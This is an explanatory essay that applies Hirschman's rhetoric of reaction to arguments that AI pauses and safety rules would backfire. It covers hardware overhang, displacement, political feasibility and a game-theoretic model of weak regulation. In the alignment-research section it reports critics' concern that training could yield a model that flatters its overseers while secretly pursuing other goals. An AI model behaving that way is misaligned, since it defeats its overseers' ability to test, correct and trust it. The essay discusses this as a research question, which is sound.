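# Hirschman's rhetoric of reaction and the claim that AI interventions will backfire

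## Hirschman's three objections to reform and what each one claims

People who oppose a reform often accept its aim but object that it will backfire. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman sorted such objections into three types. The perversity claim is that the reform will worsen the problem it is meant to solve. The futility claim is that it will leave the problem essentially unchanged. The jeopardy claim is that it will damage something else of value, such as liberty, growth or security. Hirschman was writing about two centuries of European and American politics, but people now raise the same objections to AI pauses, safety rules and safety research, and also to using AI systems.

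In September 2026, for example, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argued in an essay that developers should pace their advances so that safety work could keep up. President Trump, as Open Magazine reported in *AI's Brake War* (2026), saw the proposal as a threat to America's lead over China, which is a jeopardy objection. An expert cited in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thought that slowing down companies and countries could be harder than negotiating the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties, which leans towards futility. The perversity objection is that careful developers would slow down and careless ones would not, so the most advanced systems would come from the people least likely to make them safe.

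### Why Hirschman wrote the book

Hirschman's project began in 1985 at a meeting of a group the Ford Foundation had assembled to make recommendations on social welfare policy. A confident conservative movement was attacking the welfare state at the time. The sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf opened the meeting with remarks on a famous 1949 lecture by the English sociologist T. H. Marshall, who had described the "development of citizenship" in the West as three stages of about a century each. In Marshall's account, people gained civil rights, such as freedom of speech and even-handed justice, in the eighteenth century. Ever larger groups gained the vote in the nineteenth. The welfare state followed in the twentieth, on the view that a citizen also needs a minimum of education, health and economic security.

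Dahrendorf argued that Marshall had been too optimistic about the last stage. Hirschman (1988) went further in *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric*, a lecture drawn from the first chapter of the book in progress. He argued that each of Marshall's advances had provoked a powerful ideological counterattack, and that the one against the welfare state might turn out to be the mildest.

Hirschman's suspicion also came from his own experience with Colombia. He worked there as an economic adviser in the 1950s and later studied a 1936 land reform law that was supposed to turn tenants into owners. According to most local accounts, the law's effects were wholly perverse, because landowners evicted their tenants to avoid it and the tenants became landless labourers. Conservatives and radicals both repeated this story. When Hirschman went through the historical record, he concluded that the law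 had produced various useful results and that people had been asserting its failure more or less by reflex.

Hirschman collected forms of argument, and he said he was not trying to refute Burke or the critics of welfare on the substance. He thought the same forms keep coming back because public opinion since the Enlightenment has tended to favour goals such as liberty, participation and the relief of poverty, so opponents who attack these goals directly will lose. Instead, they endorse the goal, sincerely or not, and then try to show that a particular way of pursuing it is a mistake. Hirschman thought this habit was most typical of conservatives, but he noted that any group out of power can pick it up, and the finished book has a chapter on the stock arguments of progressives.

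### The definitions, with a case for each

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) quotes the book's definitions in *The rhetoric of reaction redux*. The perversity thesis is that purposive action "only serves to exacerbate the condition one wishes to remedy". This is a much stronger claim than that a policy will fall short or have unpleasant side effects, because the policy must worsen the problem it was meant to fix.

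Hirschman's leading case is the reaction to the French Revolution. In 1790, well before the Terror, Edmund Burke predicted that the pursuit of the rights of man would end in "an ignoble oligarchy". Three years later Friedrich Schiller wrote that this pursuit had thrown a considerable part of Europe back into barbarism and servitude. After Napoleon's fall, the German economist Adam Müller declared that thirty years of events had proved that man without religion cannot break his chains without sinking into deeper slavery. Müller thus turned Burke's forecast about one revolution, which events could have disproved, into a law about all revolutions.

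Burke's version also built on respected ideas. Adam Smith and others in the Scottish Enlightenment had shown how self-interested actions can produce a public benefit that nobody sought. Burke kept the idea of unintended consequences but reversed it, arguing that people who sought the public good would produce a calamity.

The futility thesis is that attempts at social change will "fail to 'make a dent'" because the deep structures of society stay as they are. Hirschman called futility a law of no-motion, in contrast to perversity, which he called a law of motion. His example is the extension of the vote. Some opponents of universal suffrage feared it, while others thought it would make no real difference. In the second group's view, which Hirschman's book traces to the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, a small minority rules every society and would go on ruling whatever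 the electoral law.

The jeopardy thesis is that a reform does too much harm because it endangers "some previous, precious accomplishment". Friedrich Hayek made an objection of this kind to the welfare state, and it would apply even if the state's services were excellent. He argued that freedom is in critical danger when a government has the exclusive power to provide certain services, because it can only provide them by coercing individuals at its discretion.

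Hirschman's jeopardy thesis is narrower than the way most people now use the term. He meant the argument that a new reform threatens an older one. He restricted it this way because weighing a benefit against a very different kind of loss is difficult and subjective, so an argument that depends on it persuades fewer people. A critic who weighs old progress against new progress is comparing two things of roughly the same kind. In Sunstein's summary, the endangered thing can be any other goal or value, including economic growth. The usual AI objections are of this wider sort, such as the worry about losing a national lead over China, and they require the comparison of unlike things that Hirschman's version mostly avoids.

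The same reform can draw all three objections. Critics of English poor relief made the perversity objection in 1833, when they complained that the Poor Laws had become the "arch-creator of distress", and Charles Murray repeated it against American welfare in 1984. Others objected that welfare programmes really benefit the administrators and social workers who run them, which makes the programmes futile, at least for the poor. Hayek made the jeopardy objection, that welfare endangers liberty. Evidence that settles one objection does little to settle the others, because each needs a different test. Testing perversity means comparing the number of poor people with and without relief, testing futility means tracing who receives the money, and testing jeopardy means examining what happened to liberty.

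### The offset ratio

Hirschman's lecture contains no algebra, but his discussion of side effects translates into it easily. Let D be the direct benefit of an intervention, meaning what it would achieve if nobody changed their behaviour in response. Let k, the offset ratio, be the share of that benefit which reactions cancel. The net benefit is then

D(1 − k).

In a hypothetical case, a law requires outside testing of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, and the testing directly prevents 100 serious accidents over ten years. In response, some customers move to developers the law does not cover (displacement), and some use tested models more carelessly because they feel protected (risk compensation). Reactions may also help, for instance if developers elsewhere copy the tests.

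| What the reactions do | k | Accidents prevented, net | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 20 more accidents | −0.2 | 120 | Welcome side effects |
| Nothing | 0 | 100 | Full success |
| Cause 30 accidents | 0.3 | 70 | Partial success |
| Cause 100 accidents | 1 | 0 | Futility |
| Cause 140 accidents | 1.4 | −40 | Perversity |

Hirschman had examples for most of these rows. Negative values of k are Smith's territory, and people tend to overlook them because a pleasant surprise gives nobody a problem to solve. For k near zero he pointed to disability benefits: hardly anyone will put out their own eyes to qualify. He thought values between 0 and 1 were the typical case where side effects do eat into a policy. Compulsory seat belts may make some drivers less vigilant and so cause some accidents, but he considered it quite unlikely that fatal accidents would rise overall. (The economist Sam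 Peltzman's 1975 study of car safety rules, the classic source for the seat-belt worry, found futility and not perversity, as Sunstein notes.)

Hirschman expected partial success because governments make policy repeatedly and in small steps, so if last year's version was doing harm, someone has a good chance of noticing and correcting it. He explicitly made this conditional on policy-making being repetitive and incremental, and the condition is important for AI. Annual revisions to a testing standard meet it, but a worldwide pause that governments could try only once would not, so this reason for optimism is weaker for a pause.

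A value of k means little without a stated effect, place and period. Suppose the testing law sharply cuts accidents in the country that passes it, but risky work moves abroad. The offset could be 0.1 in that country and above 1 worldwide, so two people could quote those figures without disagreeing.

A reform can also be futile in a way the ratio does not capture. If nobody enforces the law, D is zero, there is nothing to offset, and k is undefined. Hirschman's description of futile change as surface and façade fits this case better than it fits k = 1. The distinction matters in practice because better enforcement can rescue a law that has no direct effect, but a law whose effect other people's reactions fully cancel may need a different design.

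Very often "futile" just means "small". Sunstein gives the example of an anti-smoking measure that prevents 1,000 early deaths a year. At the customary value of $10 million per life, the measure is worth about $10 billion a year, but it is easy to dismiss because it prevents only about 0.2 per cent of the roughly 480,000 deaths that smoking causes in the United States each year. k relates only to the share of a measure's benefit that survives, not to the share of the problem that the measure solves.

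Jeopardy needs a separate term. Call the damage to the other value C, so that the whole account becomes

D(1 − k) − C.

In the row where k is 0.3, the law prevents 70 accidents on balance. But testing might also delay useful products. If people judge that loss to be as bad as 50 accidents, the law is still worth having, by a margin of 20. If they judge it to be as bad as 90 accidents, the law is a mistake, even though it does what its sponsors promised.

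The condition for a worthwhile intervention can be rearranged as k < 1 − C/D. If C is 50 and D is 100, the law is not worthwhile when the offset is above one half. A moderate offset and a moderate cost can therefore outweigh a measure's benefits together, even when neither would do so alone. This means that showing a policy is neither futile nor perverse is not enough to show that it is a good idea.

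### Which objections can go together

Futility and perversity cannot both be true of the same effect, since futility requires k to equal 1 and perversity requires it to be greater than 1. Hirschman remarked that it is hard to argue both at once, so they generally come from different critics. These critics also disagree about society, since those who expect a perverse result think it responds strongly to interference, while those who expect no result think it hardly responds. Both could be right about different effects. For example, a pause might leave the worldwide pace of AI research unchanged and still make things worse on the narrower question of which developers are ahead.

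Futility and jeopardy can easily both be true of the same measure. It can achieve nothing and still take a lot of money and time, because much of that goes to compliance and enforcement whether or not the measure works.

A critic who is unsure what will happen can also honestly combine the objections as alternatives, arguing that the measure will either fail, or succeed and do harm, as long as he defends both claims. He cannot use evidence of failure to support the claim of harm, and the more likely failure is, the less likely the harm is. Suppose success would cause a net loss of 20 units and failure would cause none. If the critic is 90 per cent sure of failure, the expected loss is only 2 units. The more certain he is that a pause could never happen, the less weight he can give to the harm it would do.

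Amodei's own position on a pause has this double form. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes him calling a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". "Infeasible" is a futility claim. In support of "undesirable", he says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the technology has great benefits, and these are losses of the kind C stands for. He also says he believes AI can be built safely. If he is right, D is smaller, because a pause has less danger to remove.

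Lifland, who works at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wants a pause as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the US is serious before negotiating an international slowdown. So the two men disagree about, among other things, whether China's reaction to an American pause would raise or lower k. The pause would raise k if it prompted China to press ahead, and lower it, possibly below zero, if it led China to negotiate.

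Perversity and jeopardy are harder to separate than the algebra makes them look. Sunstein points out that the two tend to merge when one describes the goal abstractly enough. His example is a measure that gets people to eat fewer calories and leaves them "thinner but sadder". If the goal was to cut calories, the measure worked but harmed something else, which is jeopardy. The same outcome could be perversity if the goal was human welfare, which the measure may have reduced.

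A broader goal moves C inside the bracket, so that D(1 − k) − C becomes D(1 − k′), where k′ = k + C/D. Suppose the testing law has an offset of 0.3 and causes delay as bad as 90 accidents. As a law to prevent accidents, it is a partial success that causes serious delay. As a law to make people better off, it has an offset ratio of 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 and is perverse, though its effects are the same. A critic can therefore make the more striking charge by restating the reformer's purpose in broader terms. The obvious protection is to fix the goal beforehand, in the words its sponsors used. The conversion also assumes that the delay can be measured in accidents, a comparison Hirschman thought very hard to make convincingly.

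### Unintended and unanticipated effects

These objections concern what an intervention does. What the people behind it wanted and what they knew are separate matters, which discussions of backfire often confuse. An effect is unintended if the actor did not aim at it, and unanticipated if the actor did not foresee it. If a legislator expects a few companies to move abroad, regrets it, and votes for the law anyway, the effect is unintended but anticipated. Hirschman blurred this distinction. He wrote that human actions have unintended consequences because foresight is imperfect, but imperfect foresight explains only the consequences that nobody anticipated.

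The standard analysis of unanticipated consequences is *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, which the American sociologist Robert Merton published in 1936. Merton warned against assuming that unforeseen consequences must be undesirable, and he listed five reasons people fail to foresee the consequences of their actions.

The plainest source of unanticipated consequences in Merton's account is ignorance. People have to act before they know enough, and finding out more takes time and effort that they need for other things. The second source is error, which can enter anywhere from the first reading of a situation to the execution of the plan. People commonly assume, for example, that whatever worked last time will work again. The third source, which Merton called the "imperious immediacy of interest", is wanting the immediate result so badly that one does not stop to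 consider what else will follow, although one could have. Basic values can have a similar effect, because someone who acts from duty may not regard the consequences as relevant. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and self-denial produced wealth, which then wore away the self-denial.

The last source is public prediction, which can change the behaviour it describes and so prove false. Merton's example was Marx, whose forecast of ever-greater misery among workers helped spread labour organisation, which slowed the trend he had forecast.

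This last source also applies to warnings of backfire. Suppose a critic predicts that a safety rule will drive risky work abroad, and the drafters respond by negotiating a common standard with other countries. The harm never appears, and the critic looks foolish even though the warning helped prevent it. Hirschman hoped for something like this, and thought reformers who knew the standard objections might take extra care to guard against the effects those objections predict. A prediction can also help cause what it describes. Hirschman thought it arguable that the many writers who disparaged parliaments and majorities before the First World War bore some responsibility for the later collapse of democracy in Italy and Germany.

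Hirschman had a sharper complaint about how critics use the idea of unintended consequences. The idea entered social thought as a reason to be uncertain about how any action will turn out. A critic who announces that a reform will produce the exact opposite of its aim has returned to certainty and claims the foresight he denies to the reformer. It is a separate question whether this habit counts against the truth of any particular warning.

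### Two kinds of AI intervention

In all of Hirschman's cases, somebody proposes a law or a right and somebody else defends the existing order against it. AI does not fit this pattern well, because the existing order is changing quickly. Releasing a new AI system to millions of people is a deliberate change with disputed effects, and so is a law that restricts the release, so either can be the "intervention". If the intervention is the release, D is whatever the system does for its users, and the critic fears the technology. If it is the law, D is the harm the law prevents, and the critic fears the law.

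As a result, people quite often take one side of the argument about backfire when the subject is technology and the other side when it is regulation. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, suggested in an interview that fears of AI harming people are overblown, and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), that "this is becoming a panic". He also opposes making developers seek official approval, and would rather have product liability discipline them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. (Liability is a rule too, so this is a preference among interventions and not a rejection of all of them.)

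The researcher Katja Grace shows the opposite pattern in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). Grace wants the public to understand the costs of unchecked AI development and is impatient with colleagues who worry about over-regulation. Grace writes that the stakes of regulating too much are "minuscule" next to those of regulating too little, and that a society that stopped AI development would probably not keep it stopped for an extremely long time.

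Amodei has both raised these objections and faced them. He raises futility and jeopardy against a pause, and when he proposed five kinds of federal regulation for frontier AI companies in November 2026, his proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic" (Terry, 2026, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*).

None of these positions is inconsistent in itself. Grace argues that even if restraint does the harm people fear, C is very small beside D. People can dispute that estimate, but accepting it doesn't require them to dismiss warnings of backfire in general. Inconsistency becomes a risk when the premise is general. In 1971 Jay Forrester, a pioneer of computer models of society, argued that social systems contain too much feedback for the human mind to interpret, and that programmes sometimes bring about the reverse of what their designers want. Someone who uses that premise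 to oppose an AI law has to explain why it does not apply equally to the release of a powerful AI system, which also acts on a society full of feedback. Someone who argues that Chinese developers would overtake American ones during an American pause has no such problem, because that premise concerns only the pause, and people can accept or reject it whatever they think of the technology.

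## Perversity: the claim that pauses and safety rules make AI more dangerous

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their largest models for six months, and thousands of people signed it. Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's account of the debate, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous and might even destroy the world, but they disagreed about what a pause would be and whether it would help or do harm. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month halt the letter had asked for.

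Since both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe, the opponents of a pause had to argue that it would bring one closer. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, did this most fully in an essay called *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. The essay has three main premises:

1. Researchers learn to make AI safe by testing ideas on real models and correcting what goes wrong, so a halt to stronger models makes their research worse.
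2. Hardware keeps improving during a pause, so AI capabilities jump when the pause ends, and a jump is far more dangerous than steady progress.
3. Only some countries would join a realistic pause, so AI work would move to places and people that take less care.

Belrose calls this opposition to a pause "disjunctive". Belrose thinks the world probably cannot set up a global pause that would do what its supporters want, and that such a pause would do net harm if it did come about, because enforcing it could lead to permanent tyranny. The three premises concern the partial pause that Belrose thinks governments might adopt. Belrose assumes that AI would keep improving steadily in countries outside the pause, though somewhat more slowly than before. Belrose therefore expects the pause to partly succeed in slowing AI development worldwide, with an offset ratio below 1. The perverse effect would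 be on safety, because the slower progress would be of a more dangerous kind.

### Alignment research without stronger models

Alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want. Belrose argues that nobody gets a complex system right on the first try, so researchers have to watch a model misbehave, choose a correction and try again. A pause in 2023 would have limited them to models no stronger than GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, which Belrose thought was already fairly well aligned. As evidence of what would follow, Belrose points to the period before 2020, when researchers had no general-purpose language model to study and relied on theory and toy experiments. In Belrose's view, their theories did little good and left some misleading ideas behind.

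Other participants disputed this history. Daniel Filan pointed out that Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, one of Belrose's examples of theory that had aged badly, got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took. Rafael Harth and Steven Byrnes, among others, raised the more serious doubt that training a model to behave well might produce a system that says nice things to the people who have power over it and secretly has other goals. If so, repeated testing and correction could improve the model's behavior without making it safer. Belrose's answer is that developers can read and change every connection inside a neural network, which nobody can do with the brain of a child or a pet. But being able to read the connections doesn't mean understanding them, and critics doubted that anyone could yet tell a model with good aims from one that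 behaves well only in the situations covered in its training.

The comparison with the years before 2020 is also weaker than it looks. Researchers then had no capable models, but during a pause they would keep every model that companies had already built, and those models are now much stronger than GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A pause starting now would still prevent safety researchers from studying the next generation of models, but they would have plenty to study in the existing ones.

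Some advocates of a pause accept Belrose's point about research and conclude that the pause should come late. Astral Codex Ten calls this a "surgical" pause. It would start just before AI became dangerous, when researchers had the most advanced models to experiment on, and would last slightly less than the careful developers' lead over their rivals. But nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is.

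A government could also restrict the release of models but not their training. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 essay from a group that studies how AI develops, notes that safety research could still get most of the benefit of progress under such a rule if companies shared unreleased models with safety researchers. But society would get less practice living with the technology, and companies would still be learning how to build more powerful systems.

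How much a pause would harm alignment research therefore depends on when it starts and what it forbids. People's estimates of the harm also depend on how well they think the research is going. David Manheim, who argued in the debate for a pause linked to new regulation, concluded that the disagreement was almost entirely about predictions rather than values. Those who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause.

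### The arithmetic of hardware overhang

AI improves partly through better methods and partly through more computing power. Most proposals for a pause restrict the training of models but not chip research, since chips have many other uses. Belrose argues that better chips would therefore accumulate during a pause. When the pause ended, companies could use all this new computing power, called a hardware overhang, at once.

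Belrose assumes that computing performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021. After a pause of t years, a fixed budget would then buy 2^(t/2.5) times as much computing power. A ten-year pause allows four doublings, so the budget would buy 16 times as much. A six-month pause allows a fifth of a doubling, so it would buy about 1.15 times as much.

Chips have improved faster than that in recent years. Epoch AI estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 49 per cent more performance each year, which means a doubling every 1.7 years. The table shows how many times more computing power the same budget would buy at the end of a pause.

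| Length of pause | Doubling every 2.5 years (Belrose) | Growth of 49% a year (Epoch AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Two years | 1.74 | 2.22 |
| Five years | 4 | 7.3 |
| Ten years | 16 | 54 |

The ten-year figure in the last column is very rough. Epoch AI's error range for annual growth is 36 to 66 per cent, which compounds over ten years to a factor of between about 22 and about 160. The figure also extends a trend from only three years of data over ten years.

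Even so, frontier developers are used to large steps. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it grows by 49 per cent in about three months. Each year of a pause would therefore store up about three months of ordinary growth. A six-month pause would store up about six weeks, and a ten-year pause about two and a half years.

These calculations assume that companies have the same budget after the pause as before. If they kept buying chips during the pause and their training capacity kept growing at its old rate, a six-month pause could end with training runs about 2.2 times (√5) as large. In a short pause, chip purchases matter more than improvements in the chips.

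### Would companies catch up?

According to AI Impacts, stored computing power produces a jump only if the restriction ends suddenly (or companies find a way around it) and companies can catch up with where they would have been without it.

Both conditions, a sudden end to the pause and full catch-up afterwards, can fail. A government could avoid a sudden end by raising a limit on training in stages or replacing it with a system of safety tests. Belrose replies that politicians are unlikely to manage a careful phase-out, and that even under a good one, the legally available hardware would improve faster than it would have without a pause. Full catch-up is also doubtful, because a company learns from each training run how to do a larger one. A paused company would also lose some of the revenue, investment and staff that AI products bring in, which help to build the next model.

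The history of other technologies gives the idea little support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, also from 2023, searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where a steady trend paused because of an outside cause and then rapidly returned to its old path.

The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the war diverted industry, and did not properly resume until 1963. Jet engines had meanwhile been developed for aircraft, and once somebody put one in a car, records fell quickly for two years. But speeds did not quite reach the old trend before progress stopped again. Few people were spending much money on land speed records, so a more valuable technology might have adopted a similar advance sooner. Progress in optical cables paused and then fully recovered, but the pause was caused by a technical difficulty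 in the cables themselves, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a ban.

Warships may be a better example. Tonnage figures seem to show an overhang for the American navy after the interwar treaty limits, and possibly for the Italian navy, but not for the navies of the other great powers.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why overhangs are rare. Governments often extend temporary bans, and when they lift one, they tend to leave stricter rules behind. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, and strict guidelines followed. A ban also leads investors and students to expect a poor future for the field. It reduces demand for whatever the paused industry buys, so its suppliers' progress slows too.

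A commenter on the AI Impacts essay objected that many technologies are held back by their own research problems, but AI may be held back mainly by computing power, which will keep getting cheaper whether or not anyone pauses frontier AI.

The chips' dependence on AI weakens the objection. Jet engines would have improved without racing cars, which were a negligible part of the market. Spending on AI chips, however, rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, in constant dollars, according to Epoch AI. A long pause would remove much of the reason to design better chips. The 49 per cent rate comes from a boom, so it is probably too high for a decade in which nobody could train a larger model.

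The overhang argument therefore applies mainly to a pause that lasts for years, lets companies keep collecting chips, and ends abruptly. It is a weak objection to a six-month halt in which companies do not stockpile chips, and a weaker one to the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei has proposed, during which chips would improve by about 10 per cent at most.

### Progress is already speeding up

Belrose's fear of a jump depends on a comparison with gradual progress without a pause, in which each model is only modestly stronger than the last and researchers can use well-tested systems to help control new ones. Belrose thought gradual progress was likely because the returns to extra computing power diminish and because capabilities that seemed to appear suddenly looked gradual when researchers measured them better.

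Progress has since sped up. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around the time companies released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, in 2024. Since then, the top score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year, while non-reasoning models have improved by 6. The speed-up may not be general, because the measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers during training. Belrose was right that progress would be steady, at least on this index, which has risen in a fairly straight line since the change, but the line is much steeper than before.

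AI may also speed up AI research. In May 2026, METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate this research before fully automating it.

This weakens the case against a pause in one way, because a rapid jump in capabilities is now a serious possibility even without a pause. A critic therefore cannot attribute the whole danger of a jump to pausing. AI Impacts also argues that time is most valuable to safety researchers when AI is close to being dangerous, because they then have stronger models to study and a clearer idea of what they face. Delay is therefore worth more if rapid acceleration is near.

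But the same acceleration could make progress after a pause more sudden. Companies could use their stored chips to run AI systems that do research, as well as to train larger models, and those systems would find improvements faster than people did. Cars and optical cables can't design their own successors, so the old comparison with them misses this effect. Belrose's worry about jumps may therefore be better founded than it was in 2023, though the assumption that progress would be gradual without a pause is not.

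### Displacement to less careful developers

Belrose expects a partial pause to send AI work elsewhere. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries could rent computing power abroad. The least safety-conscious researchers could join foreign companies, perhaps without leaving home. Other governments would invest heavily to get ahead during the pause.

For this to be perverse, the displaced work has to be dangerous enough to outweigh all the work that simply stops. Let m be the share of the restricted work that reappears elsewhere, and let h be how dangerous that work is compared with the work it replaces. The offset ratio is then

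k = m × h.

If 30 per cent of the paused work reappears, it has to be more than 3.3 times as dangerous as it was before for the pause to backfire. If 80 per cent reappears, it has to be more than 1.25 times as dangerous. People who assume that foreign developers are less careful are making a claim about how dangerous the work becomes (h), but they also need to estimate how much of it reappears (m).

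In the short run, m is probably well below 1 for an American pause. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including Chinese-made chips. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest American one, and a new data centre of the largest size takes about two years to build. So foreign developers could not quickly replace the work that American developers stopped, unless they could buy or rent the idle American chips.

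Participants in the 2023 debate broadly agreed that a successful pause would include a ban on exporting advanced chips to countries that did not take part. Such a ban would slow displacement, but it would also give those countries more reason to make their own chips, and m would rise over many years. (Whether governments could enforce a worldwide pause is a separate dispute.) The figures also show where the chips are, not how well people use them, so a country with a tenth of the computing power could be much closer to the frontier than that share suggests.

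A related worry is that a country that pauses could lose its lead. If America paused for a year and China did not, China would be a year closer afterwards, even if no company or researcher had moved. This worry doesn't require m to be large, but it does require believing that who is ahead matters a great deal for safety. Someone who thinks neither country knows how to control the most powerful systems will give it less weight.

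A critic can reasonably expect some displacement and some overhang, but the worst cases of the two are also difficult to combine. A large overhang takes many years to build, but Belrose expects pressure to lift the pause as soon as other countries start to catch up. If the pause ended after two years, better chips would have roughly doubled the computing power a given budget could buy. If foreign developers had meanwhile kept training larger models, much of the jump at the end would only bring American companies up to a level that others had already reached.

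### Leicht's argument about the second-best pause

In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt the construction of data centres in the United States. This would avoid much of the overhang problem, because companies could not build new data centres in which to stockpile computing power. A week later, the policy writer Anton Leicht attacked the bill on different grounds in *Press Play To Continue*. Leicht addresses readers who care mainly about catastrophic risk and are willing to pay a high economic price to avoid it, and argues that they should still oppose the campaign for a pause because of the kind of pause that politics would deliver.

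Leicht's argument begins with the claim that AI is developing under lucky conditions. Developers are already using about as much computing power as exists, so there is little overhang today. Several private companies share the lead, and liberal democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht doubts that a new start would turn out as well.

Leicht then predicts that a pause could pass in Congress only with the votes of people who worry about jobs, the environment, the power of technology companies and other issues. Most of those interests have bigger lobbies than catastrophic risk does, so Leicht expects safety advocates to lose the provisions they need most when the details are settled, such as export controls or limits on how companies use AI internally. A treaty would take years, and the sponsors would want a victory before the next presidential primaries, so they would pass a domestic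 pause and leave the international part for later.

The last step is that money, talent and computing power would move to other countries, beyond the reach of American voters and laws. A single country that refused to join a later treaty could become the new centre of AI development. Leicht accepts that a partial win is worth taking in most areas of policy, but thinks a partial pause is worse than none.

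The intervention here is the campaign for a pause, and the pause itself is one possible result. If an international pause would prevent 100 units of harm and a purely American one would add 50, the campaign does net harm when it makes an American pause more than twice as likely as an international one. A pause advocate disputed both the size of the harm and the odds in a published point-by-point reply.

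The author replies that the purpose of a pause is to buy time to improve the situation, and rejects the idea that it means starting again under new conditions. The author also thinks that it hardly matters who wins a race that will probably end in human extinction, and that the acceleration from taking people out of AI research will far exceed any effect of stored computing power.

The reply predicts that America's national security officials would strongly oppose a one-sided pause, and that the president would then veto it or try to make it international. It also finds Leicht's forecast oddly precise, because it requires safety advocates to have enough influence to get a pause through Congress but too little to affect what was in it. The reply also questions what Leicht's own plan would achieve. Leicht wants transparency rules first, then a market of independent auditors, and then narrow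 measures to address what the auditors find. The plan does not cover what happens if they find that only a worldwide halt would be safe.

Leicht answered that the "starting again" argument was underdeveloped but still sound. A pause would damage AI companies' finances so badly that the present industry might not survive, and determined people would look for ways to build advanced AI without huge, visible data centres. The national security officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law through months or years of negotiation, but not strong or interested enough to block it. Leicht thinks this forecast is just as precise as the one criticised in the reply.

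That seems a fair answer, but it leaves both sides guessing about American politics. The bill offers a little evidence. It would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable laws, so its sponsors had not dropped the safety advocates' demands when they introduced it. Leicht considers export controls inadequate because supply chains can move and other countries already own chips. That objection is stronger against a ten-year pause than against a two-year one.

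Leicht also reports that moderate Democrats attacked the bill within hours of its introduction, and doubts that any such coalition will hold together. If it does not, no pause will pass, and the campaign's main harm is the second one Leicht mentions, that it associates concern about catastrophic risk with a losing cause and makes other safety laws harder to pass. This effect is plausible but hard to measure.

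Realism about politics can also favour imperfect rules. The research institute LawAI, writing about California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, argues that critics often find real faults in AI laws but draw the wrong conclusion from them. If these laws fail, it says, the likely result is a worse law or none. A flawed rule should therefore be compared with the likely alternative. *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?* (Dickens 2026) starts from the view that the world should ban superintelligent AI until someone can prove it safe, but still treats the value of weaker rules as an open question.

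### How a weak safety rule can reduce safety

The perversity thesis often lacks a mechanism that readers can check by hand, but *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) provides one. The paper models two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist then adapts it for a particular use, such as writing up doctors' clinical notes.

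The developer acts first and brings the product to a safety level s₀. The specialist can then raise it to a higher level, s₁. In the simplest version, each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds, and the product earns revenue equal to its final safety. (Customers will pay more for a safer product.) If the companies split the revenue evenly, their profits are

developer: s₁/2 − s₀²

specialist: s₁/2 − (s₁ − s₀)².

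Either company can walk away, in which case both earn nothing.

The solution starts with the specialist, who moves last. Each extra unit of safety brings the specialist half a unit of revenue, but each costs more to add than the one before. The specialist's best choice is to add 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer can predict this, faces the same trade-off, and also supplies 0.25. Without regulation, the final level of safety is therefore 0.50, and each company makes a profit of 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

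Now suppose a law requires the specialist's finished product to reach a safety level of at least 0.40, which is below its current level of 0.50. The law changes what happens if the developer invests nothing in safety. Without the law, the specialist would stop at 0.25, leaving the developer with 0.125. With it, the specialist has to reach 0.40 alone, and will do so because that still leaves a profit of 0.04. The developer then collects 0.20 without spending anything on safety. That is more than the 0.1875 it gets by investing, so it stops investing and the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.40.

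The same reasoning works for any floor that applies only to the specialist. A developer who does nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 only when the floor is above 0.375.

- Below 0.375, the floor changes nothing and safety stays at 0.50.
- Between 0.375 and 0.50, safety drops to the level of the floor.
- Above 0.50, safety rises with the floor. The developer contributes just enough to stop the specialist from leaving, so the specialist makes no profit.
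- Above 2, no arrangement is profitable and both companies quit.

If the rule instead sets a floor for both companies, so that the developer has to reach 0.5 and the finished product has to reach 1, each company adds 0.5. Safety doubles, and each company makes 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, more than it made with no rule.

| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
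|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
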